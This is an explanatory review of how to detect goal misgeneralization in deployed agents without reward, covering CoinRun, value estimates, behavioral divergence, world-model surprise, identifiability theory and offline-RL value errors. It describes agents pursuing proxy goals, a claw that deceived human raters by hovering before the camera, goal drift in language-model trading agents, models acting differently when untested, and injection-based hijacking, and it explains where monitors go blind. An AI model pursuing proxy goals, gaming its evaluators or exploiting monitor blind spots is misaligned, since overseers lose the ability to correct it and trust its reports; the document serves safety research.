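# Detecting goal failure in deployed agents when no reward or feedback arrives

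## What goal failure is and why it can go unnoticed

Goal failure occurs when a deployed agent competently pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. An agent here is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, from a game-playing network to a language model that trades stocks. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game whose character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the right-hand end, and it generally ignored the coin on the way.

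The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and numerical feedback. Its policy is the rule that turns each observation (here the picture on the screen) into probabilities for the possible actions. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action: 10 for touching the coin, 0 for everything else. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains two parts side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic takes the same picture as input and estimates how much reward will follow, and training uses that estimate to work out whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than usual. The critic's output, the value estimate, approximates

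V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

the average total of the rewards R that follow situation s if the agent keeps to its policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With the value of 0.999 used in CoinRun, a coin worth 10 that lies a hundred steps ahead adds about 9 to the estimate, and one that lies a thousand steps ahead adds less than 4. The critic needs reward only while it is learning. Afterwards it produces a number for every picture, whether or not any reward arrives to confirm it.

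Moving the coin is a distribution shift, meaning that situations at deployment follow a different pattern from those in training. The new situations are called out-of-distribution. On the training levels, "go to the coin" (the intended objective) and "go right" (the behavioral objective, the one the agent's conduct appears to optimize) earned the same reward, so the reward favored neither. This kind of goal failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general pattern as a proxy goal that leads to much the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior in a new environment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between two goals can produce goal misgeneralization.

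### Failures that look similar

An agent can also do badly because it no longer acts competently, which is called capability failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both capability failure and goal failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a hidden order, and it trained beside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they restored the view and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skillfully around every obstacle and was penalized repeatedly, though standing still would have brought no penalties. Anyone watching the score would have noticed the problem, but the agent's policy made no use of the penalties, even though they were part of its observations.

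Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only when the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behavior there fits some other task. Their definition does not require reinforcement learning, so it can cover language models, and it does not assume that the system represents a goal internally or wants anything.

Langosco and colleagues offer a more mathematical test, which compares how probable a recorded path is under two accounts of the system that produced it, an "agent" that pursues some reward and a "device" that merely maps what is in front of it to a move. They constructed paths of each kind in a small grid world. The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square came from an agent, and 0.07 for an aimless path. But a path to the right square also scored 0.9999, so the test distinguishes competent from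 incompetent behavior without identifying the goal. Their definition therefore also requires low reward in the new environment, but deployed systems tend to lack a measure of reward.

Recent work on language models shows a similar asymmetry. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) splits a model's error into squared bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the scatter between attempts. On science questions and coding tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, so their failures on long tasks looked more like accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong aim. Bias is only a rough counterpart of a wrong goal, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question may be mistaken about the physics. The distinction matters for detection because variance can be computed by running the same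 task many times and comparing the results, while bias can only be measured against a correct answer.

A misspecified reward is a fault in the training signal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a simulated claw that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball from human approval. It learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, where it seemed to be grasping the ball, and people approved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also distinguishes "goal misspecification" from "goal misgeneralisation". Both can lead to goal failure, but they differ in whether the reward shows it. The claw scored well, so even a complete record of its reward would not have revealed the failure, whereas the CoinRun agent's low score would have.

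Finally, hijacking is a security problem. NIST's *Technical Blog* (NIST is the US standards institute) defines it as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that an agent may take in, such as an email or a web page, and so causes the agent to do harm. The CoinRun failure involved no attacker. An alarm that reacts to odd behavior may well go off in either case, but fixing a hijacked agent starts with its inputs, while fixing goal misgeneralization starts with the agent's training.

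### A fixed goal in a changing world

Most systems built with reinforcement learning stop learning when they go into use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and give as examples the Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. If the policy is frozen, whatever goal it acts toward usually stays the same too. Goal failure then happens because the world has changed and that goal no longer matches the intended one.

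There is some evidence that learned goals stay consistent in new surroundings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and color in mazes, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object to some of the agent's choices. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage with a different target. These are toy mazes, but the results are evidence against expecting an agent with the wrong goal to reveal it by behaving erratically.

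A language-model agent's weights also normally stay fixed during a task, but its behavior depends on its context, the running text of instructions, messages and results, which grows with every step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found that agents managing a simulated stock portfolio moved away from their assigned goal under pressure from news items and emails, a failure called goal drift. In a follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that most newer models resisted the same pressure, but many adopted a weaker agent's drift when they continued from its transcript. A monitor for such agents has to look for goals that change during a task as well as goals that were wrong from the start.

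### Why no reward arrives

The simplest reason a deployed agent gets no reward is that a simulator computed the reward during training. The CoinRun program tracks the coin's position and adds 10 when the character touches it, but no such program runs in a street or a kitchen. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problem that ordinary training cannot simply continue in a new environment that offers no reward signal.

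In other cases somebody could supply the reward, at a cost. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who rates an agent's work and then leaves. The task and the ratings the supervisor would give stay the same, but the agent no longer receives them. Sensors that fail, or that cover only part of a site, have the same effect. The paper's mathematical framework puts a "monitor" between the environment and the agent, which either passes on the true reward or replaces it with a symbol for "unobserved". *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the extreme case, in which no reward ever reaches the agent, "hopeless".

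Reward may also come too late. Behdin and colleagues concede that a long delay makes it hard to tell which action caused an outcome. They contrast a robot vacuum cleaner in the factory, where instruments can score every situation, with the same machine in a home, where feedback is sporadic. Delay is worse for detecting a goal failure than for training an agent, because a complaint that arrives too late to prevent the damage can still improve the next version.

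Some deployed systems get prompt feedback. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day, records whether programmers accept its suggestions, and each cycle of deployment and data collection takes one and a half to two hours. The ride-hailing company Lyft updates its matching of drivers and riders from live outcomes. Behdin and colleagues argue that such systems should never stop learning, but they limit the argument to deployments with a trustworthy reward signal. Even there, an accepted suggestion shows only that a programmer liked the code, which may still be wrong.

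### Four families of signal

When no reward arrives, a monitor has to rely on label-free signals, which are quantities it can compute during deployment without reward, correct answers or human verdicts. These signals fall into four families.

A monitor can record the critic's value estimate, V(s), at each step and compare it with the values typical of training or with the value one step earlier. By the formula above, while no reward arrives, an accurate estimate should rise on average by a factor of 1/γ per step as the expected reward draws nearer. A sudden fall means that the critic now predicts less reward, often because of trouble such as an enemy in the way. Value estimates are weaker evidence about whether the agent is pursuing the right goal, because the critic learned from the same levels as the actor and may assign high value to the wrong thing.

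Behavioral divergence is a measured difference between an agent's current behavior and a reference, such as its past behavior or another policy. For policies that output probabilities, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)], summed over the actions a. It is zero when the current probabilities p equal the reference probabilities q, and positive otherwise. Arike and colleagues used a simpler measure based on how the agent spent its budget. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its assigned goal during an undisturbed baseline run, and 60% during the test run, its drift score is 0.2. This requires a list of which stocks serve which goal, and a company that deploys an agent may have no such list. Comparing an agent with its own past can also miss a failure. In CoinRun, the agent's behavior hardly changed, and it failed because it kept running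 right when it should have turned toward the coin.

A self-consistency check compares two outputs of the same agent. For example, it can test whether the actor heads for the situations that the critic rates highest, or whether a language-model agent's account of its work matches the log of its actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic disagreed in CoinRun. The check is easy to run because it needs no reference outside the agent, but agreement is weak evidence that the agent has the right goal, since both outputs may reflect the same wrong one.

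World-model surprise requires a world model, a learned component that predicts the next observation from earlier ones and the action taken. The surprise of an observation is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it beforehand. With natural logarithms, an event with an even chance scores 0.7 and a one-in-a-thousand event scores 6.9. Surprise is measured against the environment as the model learned it. An argument by Ngo and colleagues suggests how this signal could miss a wrong goal. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions make capability failure rarer, but if the rating model is biased, they also help the agent reach the wrong goal, possibly with very little surprise.

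### Scoring a detector

A detector turns a signal into an alarm, usually by applying a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of real failures that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real failure, and it depends heavily on how rare failures are. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 episodes contain a goal failure, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so its precision is about 15%.

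A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The area does not depend on how rare failures are, so a detector can score well and still overwhelm its users with false alarms. The area does depend on what the researchers counted as a failure. A detector that responds to every CoinRun level with a displaced coin would look excellent at spotting new situations, but it would be just as likely to raise an alarm for an agent that turned back and collected the coin.

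Detection timing needs to be measured separately. In CoinRun, the modest harm occurs when the agent passes the coin for the last time, so an alarm raised at the far wall comes too late to prevent it. Scores computed over whole episodes don't show this delay, because the detector can use evidence from after the harm. A late alarm can still keep the agent from entering the next level.

"Label-free" can also mean two things. Some detectors need no labels at deployment but needed them in training. A classifier trained on recorded failures is one example, and so in a sense is any critic, because it learned from reward. Other detectors, such as a world model fitted only to observations and actions, needed no labels in training either. A detector that learned from labels may itself fail under distribution shift if the next goal failure does not resemble the recorded ones. Setting a threshold also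 takes some knowledge. Episodes known to be acceptable are enough to set the false-positive rate, but measuring the true-positive rate requires known failures. In experiments, researchers can identify failures from the reward, which they still compute but hide from the detector.

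## Theory: what can be inferred about a goal without reward

Someone monitoring a deployed agent has its inputs, its actions and perhaps its weights, but no reward. Several theoretical papers examine how much of the agent's goal could be inferred from this information, even with an unlimited amount of it. Their results are mostly negative, but they also show which extra information would help.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

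*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an environment as a set of random variables linked by cause and effect, including the agent's decision and the utility U, the number that training is meant to increase. A distribution σ fixes how the environment behaves, for example where coins tend to appear. Training covers a set S of such distributions, usually far smaller than the set of all possible ones. An agent is "robustly capable" on S with respect to U if its policy maximizes expected utility under every σ in S.

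Training is ambiguous between U and a rival utility U′ if both have the same optimal policies throughout training:

argmax_π E_σ^π[U] = argmax_π E_σ^π[U′] for every σ in S.

Here E_σ^π[U] is the expected utility of policy π under σ, and argmax picks out the policies for which it is largest. The rival "substantially diverges" from U if, under some distribution σ*, every policy that is optimal for U′ does very badly by U:

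E_σ*^π[U] ≪ max_ρ E_σ*^ρ[U] for every π that is optimal for U′ under σ*,

where ρ ranges over all policies. The paper attaches no number to "≪". If training is ambiguous, σ* must lie outside S, because inside S the optimal policies coincide.

The last definition concerns the training strategy, which comprises the objective, the data and the algorithm. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Lemma 1 states that if a strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S, and training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′, the strategy may produce an agent that pursues U′ outside S. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for U′ under every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U within S, so training may produce it. Under σ* it still pursues U′ and so performs very poorly by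 U.

The lemma establishes a possibility but not how likely it is. Its strongest assumption is indifference, since real training algorithms favor some policies over others, such as those a network can represent more easily. This bias may favor the intended goal or the rival, and in CoinRun it favored the rival goal of running right. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally in every situation, which no real agent does.

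The lemma's condition is stronger than necessary for failure, though, because training can include some situations that separate the two goals and still leave the wrong one in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which usually lies in the top left corner. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the cheese lies elsewhere in one training maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can leave this habit unchanged. The paper's first theorem proves more generally that failure is possible whenever the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

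Its second theorem describes a training objective that distinguishes reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. An adversary chooses the mazes in which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score, and training minimizes that shortfall. An agent that ignored the cheese would soon meet many mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Any policy within a small margin of the optimum on this objective stays within the same margin in deployment, whatever mix of these mazes it meets. The guarantee requires a simulator that can produce mazes that separate the two goals and a reward that is correct in them, so the reward still has to supply information about the intended goal.

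### One agent, two intentions

Lemma 1 concerns what training can produce, but it also suggests a limit on detection. The paper does not derive this limit, though the derivation takes only a few lines.

Suppose two utilities, U and U′, give the same rewards in training. A trained agent's whole history is then consistent with its designers having wanted either one. An agent that pursues U′ fails if the designers wanted U, but does exactly what they wanted if they wanted U′. Everything a monitor can compute from the agent and its deployment observations is the same in both cases, including value estimates, action probabilities, prediction errors and even a complete reading of the network's weights. A detector that uses only this information therefore gives the same output in both cases and cannot tell whether the agent has failed.

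On such pairs of cases, a detector's true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate at every threshold, so it is no better than guessing. To do better, it needs information about the intended objective from a source other than the agent or the stream.

For example, an agent starts in the bottom left square of a five-by-five grid and moves one square at a time. In training, a star always lies in the top right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal square, and the discount factor is 0.9. "Reach the star" and "reach the top right corner" give the same reward at the same moment in every training episode, so the same training run produces the same agent whichever goal the designers intended. In deployment, the star lies in the top left corner, but the agent still walks eight squares to the top right corner.

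Suppose the critic also learned to follow the corner. Its estimate starts at 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and rises by a factor of 1/0.9 per step until it reaches 1 just before arrival. The agent moves as it always did, so its divergence from its past behavior is zero. Only the world model reacts. If it gave a star in the top left corner a one-in-a-thousand chance, the first picture has a surprise of 6.9.

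| Quantity | Designers wanted the star | Designers wanted the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate at the start | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Divergence from past behavior | 0 | 0 |
| Actor and critic agree | yes | yes |
| Surprise at the first picture | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Discounted reward, hidden from the monitor | 0 | 0.48 |

The surprise correctly indicates that something is unusual, but if the star is a sticker and the corner holds the charging dock, it is a false alarm about the goal. A critic that had learned to follow the star would not show which destination is right either. Its estimate would start at 0.73 and fall with every step to the right, so a self-consistency check would raise the same alarm whether or not the corner was the right destination.

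Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related result about testing. If two hypotheses about a model's alignment lead to the same distribution over everything an evaluator can observe, no decision rule based on those observations can beat chance at telling them apart. These hypotheses are about the model itself, which may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, so evidence from inside the model could help. In the grid, the agent's weights are the same whether or not the corner is the goal, so even a perfect reading of its network could show only that it heads for the corner.

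### Predicting decisions in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far an observer can predict what an agent will do in new conditions from its past behavior. The agent chooses whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its own causal model of the world. The observer has records of the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility. The main assumption, called grounding, is that the agent's model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the agent was observed.

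Two models can both be grounded in one environment but make different predictions in another. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Whether a patient does well also depends on blood pressure Z, which is 1 in 40% of patients. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The paper constructs two causal models that match the original records exactly. For the new patients, one model predicts that treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of cases and treatment 0 in 20%, while the other predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. An observer can't know which model the AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

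Sometimes an observer can rule a decision out. When the new environment fixes Z at a value z and the agent has no other information about the patient, the paper's condition reduces to a comparison of a worst case with a best case. Decision e is out if some alternative d satisfies

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) > P_e(Z = z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_e(Z = z).

The left side assumes that d fails for everyone whose blood pressure was not already z, and the right side assumes that e succeeds for all of them. In the example, the left side is 0.4 for treatment 1 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had Z = 1, and that the share of all patients who had Z = 1 and did well was 70% under treatment 1 and 30% under treatment 0. Then the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the observer can be sure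 that the AI will not choose treatment 0.

The bounds thus become informative when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. Records from several environments tighten them. Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can be ruled out if the observer knows only that some variable will behave differently, not how. CoinRun comes close to the worst case. If the coin almost never left the wall in training, the probability of "coin elsewhere" is near zero, and the condition becomes roughly 0 > 1, which cannot hold.

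A more basic difficulty for detecting goal failure is that these results assume the observer has seen the utility the agent maximizes. Suppose the medical AI has learned its own notion of health, Y*, instead of Y. If the AI maximized Y, it might estimate treatment 1 to be worse than treatment 0 by up to 0.4. If it maximizes Y*, and we assume that Y* indicates health at least 90% of the time when Y does, that bound rises to 0.64. Without any assumption linking Y* to Y, the bound is 1, the largest possible, and nothing can be inferred about the AI's choices. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* objects that this covers only proxies that remain correlated with the real utility when conditions change. Bellot and colleagues maintain that the link has to hold only in the observed data, and that the bounds allow for whatever happens elsewhere. Either way, the 90% is an assumption about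 the agent's goal, which is what a monitor wants to check.

The bounds suggest one kind of test. If an agent makes a decision the observer had ruled out, then its world model is wrong, it does not maximize expected utility, or it maximizes a different utility function, which is the only one of the three that is goal failure.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from an agent's behavior to a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem behind this. Let R list the reward for arriving in each state. Then a policy π is optimal exactly when

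(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The matrices P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, so the inequality requires the policy's action to lead to at least as much expected value as any other action. R = 0 always satisfies the inequality, because every policy is optimal when every reward is zero.

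Some of the remaining ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behavior in every environment. Other differences between rewards affect behavior only when the environment changes. In one of Amin and Singh's grids, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a small reward at a square y, which the agent passes through when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

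An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to infer an agent's goal, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of states. A single environment can leave large errors. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. A monitor usually can't choose the environments and has only the variation that occurs in deployment.

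Access to the critic only partly identifies the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible given various kinds of data, assuming an infinite amount of it. One kind is a complete table of how much reward will follow each action in each state, which is more than most critics provide. Even this table determines only an action's average reward over its possible results. If the same action leads to different results in a new environment, its average reward there could be anything. This ambiguity arises only when rewards depend on the state an action leads to. The paper also points out that the ambiguity often does no harm while the environment stays the same, because the same policy is then usually optimal under all the candidate rewards.

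In the five-by-five grid, the agent's walk past the star shows that the star is not its only goal, which no training episode could have shown. A deployed agent may therefore reveal its behavioral objective when that objective starts to matter, but information about the intended objective has to come from a source other than the agent's behavior.

### Where information about intent can come from

A written instruction is the most direct source of information about a goal. "Go to the star" settles the grid example, provided that a person or a language model can compare the instruction with the record of what happened. The instruction has to distinguish the intended goal from others the agent might be pursuing, which "finish the level" would not have done in CoinRun. The record also has to show the relevant facts.

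Asking the agent whether it followed the instruction runs into the same ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an AI that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. "Give the true label" and "give the label that the human checker would give" get the same reward if the checker makes no mistakes in training. A training strategy that is indifferent between the two may produce an AI that repeats the checker's mistakes on harder code. Similarly, an agent that learned to report on its own conduct could say what its checkers would believe.

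Divergence from a trusted reference policy, such as a human expert or an older controller with a long record, also gives information about the intended goal. However, the reference must be reliable in the new situations too, and a second agent trained on the same levels may have learned the same wrong goal. Good policies can also differ from one another. The five-by-five grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, so two agents with the same goal may share few moves, and comparing where they end up works better than comparing their moves.

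Developers can also list rival goals. A monitor can then ignore situations where every goal calls for the same action and raise an alarm only where the goals conflict. The list has to include the goal the agent learned, which is hard to guarantee because developers may not have thought of it. Methods that train several agents and look for disagreement among them produce a rough list automatically. In either case, someone still has to say which goal is intended.

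Finally, a few verdicts may arrive after the fact. A yes-or-no verdict can at best halve the number of candidate goals, so singling out one goal among 1,000 takes about ten well-chosen verdicts. Verdicts on situations where all the candidates agree contribute nothing. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short stretches of behavior can determine the reward of every possible step, while comparisons between whole episodes leave more of it undetermined. Their result assumes infinite data and human errors that follow a particular formula, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so a handful of real verdicts will determine much less.

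### When failures coincide with novelty

A detector with no information about intent can still be useful if goal failures tend to occur in unusual situations. The definitions behind Lemma 1 give some reason to expect that they do. An agent that is optimal for U throughout S cannot fail there, so every failure the lemma describes happens outside S. A perfect detector of situations outside S would therefore catch them all.

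The number of false alarms from an alarm on every novel episode would depend on how often the intended and learned goals lead to different behavior in new situations. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 episodes are novel and that 100 of those 500 contain a goal failure. The alarm then has a precision of 20%, compared with 1% for picking episodes at random. If harmless changes, such as new wall colors, raise the number of novel episodes to 5,000, the precision falls to 2%.

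Real cases don't always fit this pattern. The maze example shows that an agent with the wrong goal can also fail occasionally on the kinds of levels it trained on. A misspecified reward can cause failure without any novelty, as with the claw that hovered in front of the camera. And practical detectors measure novelty in pixels or prediction errors, so a moved coin may count as a small change and a new background as a large one.

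Whether a precision of 20% is good enough depends on how disruptive each alarm is. If the agent can pause and ask an operator which square to go to, the operator answers five questions for each failure prevented, and the answers provide the information about intent that the novelty signal lacks. The same detector may be useless if every alarm stops a factory.

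## Offline reinforcement learning: how far value estimates can be trusted

In offline reinforcement learning, developers train and evaluate policies using only logged data. Each entry in the log, called a transition, records a situation s, the action a that some earlier policy took, the reward r and the next situation s′. The approach suits medicine, driving and robotics, where trying out a half-trained policy could hurt someone. Before a new policy has run, developers must decide whether it is good enough to use, and they often base that decision on value estimates.

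Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that a different policy collected, and offline policy selection uses such estimates to choose among candidate policies. The logs contain rewards but usually lack the behavior of the policy being evaluated. Someone monitoring a deployed agent, by contrast, has plenty of the agent's behavior but no rewards. Offline RL researchers and people monitoring agents both need to know how wrong a value estimate can be without anyone noticing.

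### Why untried actions look too good

Suppose a critic rates three actions that all have a true value of 0. Each rating is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so each is correct on average. The agent picks the action with the highest rating. That rating is −1 only if all three errors are negative, which has a probability of 1/8, and it is +1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, although no action is worth more than 0. With ten actions, the expected rating of the chosen action is 0.998.

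Many training methods pass this error on. They work with Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s and continuing from there, and repeatedly update it by the rule

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Imagine a row of situations with three actions each, in which every action leads to the next situation and nothing ever earns a reward. If each rating also picks up a fresh error of +1 or −1, the highest rating in the last situation is 0.75 too high on average. One situation earlier, with γ = 0.99, the excess is 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.75, or about 1.49. Ten situations back it is about 7.8, and in a very long row it approaches 0.75/(1 − 0.99) = 75.

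An agent that acts during training can correct an overestimated value, because it tries the action, receives less reward than predicted and lowers its estimate. An agent trained on a fixed log cannot do this for actions missing from the log. Actor-critic methods can also exploit overestimates, even if they never compute a maximum over actions, because they train the actor to prefer actions that the critic rates highly.

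Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared critics' value estimates with policies' actual values on simulated tasks, from simple control problems to a robot arm and a humanoid running through corridors. For each task they trained 256 policies with three methods. Behavior cloning copies the logged actions, critic-regularized regression copies mainly those that the critic rates highly, and D4PG is free to choose whatever action the critic rates highest. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its actual value. The critics overestimated on all tasks, most for D4PG and least for behavior cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but actually produced the worst.

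A high value estimate in an unfamiliar situation is therefore weak evidence that the agent is achieving its goal. The estimate may be too high, so a monitor that waits for it to fall could miss a failure.

### Bellman error and value error

True values are rarely available, so researchers have often checked whether a critic's estimates at least fit together. The true values Q^π of a policy π satisfy the Bellman equation,

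Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γQ^π(s′, a′)],

which states that the value now equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For a critic's estimate Q, there are two errors to distinguish:

Bellman error: ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Value error: Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)

The Bellman error measures how far the critic's successive estimates disagree after accounting for reward, and the value error measures how far its estimates are from the true values. If the Bellman error is zero for every situation and action, the value error is zero too. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that when this condition isn't met, the Bellman error is a poor guide to the value error.

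The first is cancellation. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true values from the one for the estimates gives

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)].

Errors that are similar from one step to the next thus largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a critic whose estimates are all 100 too high has a Bellman error of 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. A critic that is wrong by +1 or −1 at random also has a Bellman error of size 1, because its next error averages zero. The two critics look equally good by this measure, although the first one's value error is 100 times larger. If the average size of the Bellman error along a policy's own path is 1, the average value error can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

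A second reason that a low Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate values is that the log may be missing transitions. Suppose a log contains one step, from situation A to situation B, and no reward exists anywhere, so all true values are 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that assigns 99 to A and 100 to B has a Bellman error of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. Because the log doesn't include what follows B, the critic's values can be wrong by any amount and still have zero error.

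Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether such problems arise in practice. They used five simulated walking and running bodies, each controlled by a fully trained policy, and compared three ways of training a critic. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the critic to minimize the squared Bellman error. Fitted Q evaluation fits Q(s, a) to r + γQ(s′, a′), where the second Q is a frozen copy of the critic, updated periodically. The Monte Carlo method fits the critic to the total rewards that actually followed. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so the researchers could compute the Bellman error exactly.

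With one million on-policy transitions, meaning data from the very policy under evaluation, Bellman residual minimization achieved the lowest Bellman error, fitted Q evaluation came second and Monte Carlo third. The value errors did not follow this order, and Bellman residual minimization typically had the highest. The gap widened when the data came from a noisier policy. These are the results for the humanoid body, with value error given as a fraction of the average true value:

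| Training method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimization | On-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Bellman residual minimization | Half the actions random | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | On-policy | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Half the actions random | 483.69 | 0.10 |

In the first two rows, the Bellman error fell to one-sixteenth of its value while the value error grew tenfold. On the noisy data, the critic with the much larger Bellman error was six times more accurate.

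They did find, however, that among critics trained by the same method and tested on on-policy data, a lower Bellman error went with a lower value error. A deployed agent constantly produces on-policy data, so the Bellman error might provide some useful information to a monitor that still received rewards. This assumes that the pattern still holds when the environment changes.

Random outcomes also make the Bellman error hard to measure, a problem Fujimoto and colleagues avoided by choosing deterministic tasks. If an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 depending on a coin toss, a perfect critic predicts 5 and has no Bellman error, but each observed outcome differs from the prediction by 5. Researchers call this difference on a single transition the temporal-difference error. Its average square equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the outcomes, which depends partly on the critic.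 Separating the two would require two independent outcomes of the same action in the same situation, which a log seldom contains. The review *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes that logged data cannot reveal the Bellman error without further assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reproduced the critique by Fujimoto and colleagues in a small model of capital investment with 2,000 logged transitions. It compared the critic with the true values of all 4,795 pairs of situation and action.

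### What value estimates achieved

Despite these errors, value estimates were often good enough to rank policies. Paine and colleagues re-estimated the values with fitted Q evaluation, then ranked their policies by the average estimated value of the starting situations. They compared this ranking with the actual one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation exceeded 0.9 on most tasks for behavior cloning and critic-regularized regression, but it was low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Ranking by temporal-difference error worked badly overall. The estimates were thus most reliable for policies that stayed close to the logged behavior.

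Ranking policies is easier than measuring how good each one is, because an error shared by all the candidates doesn't change their order. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a developer may still need an absolute measure of a policy's quality to judge the cost and danger of deploying it. A monitor usually needs an absolute measure too, because it watches only one policy and can compare it only with its own past or with a fixed standard.

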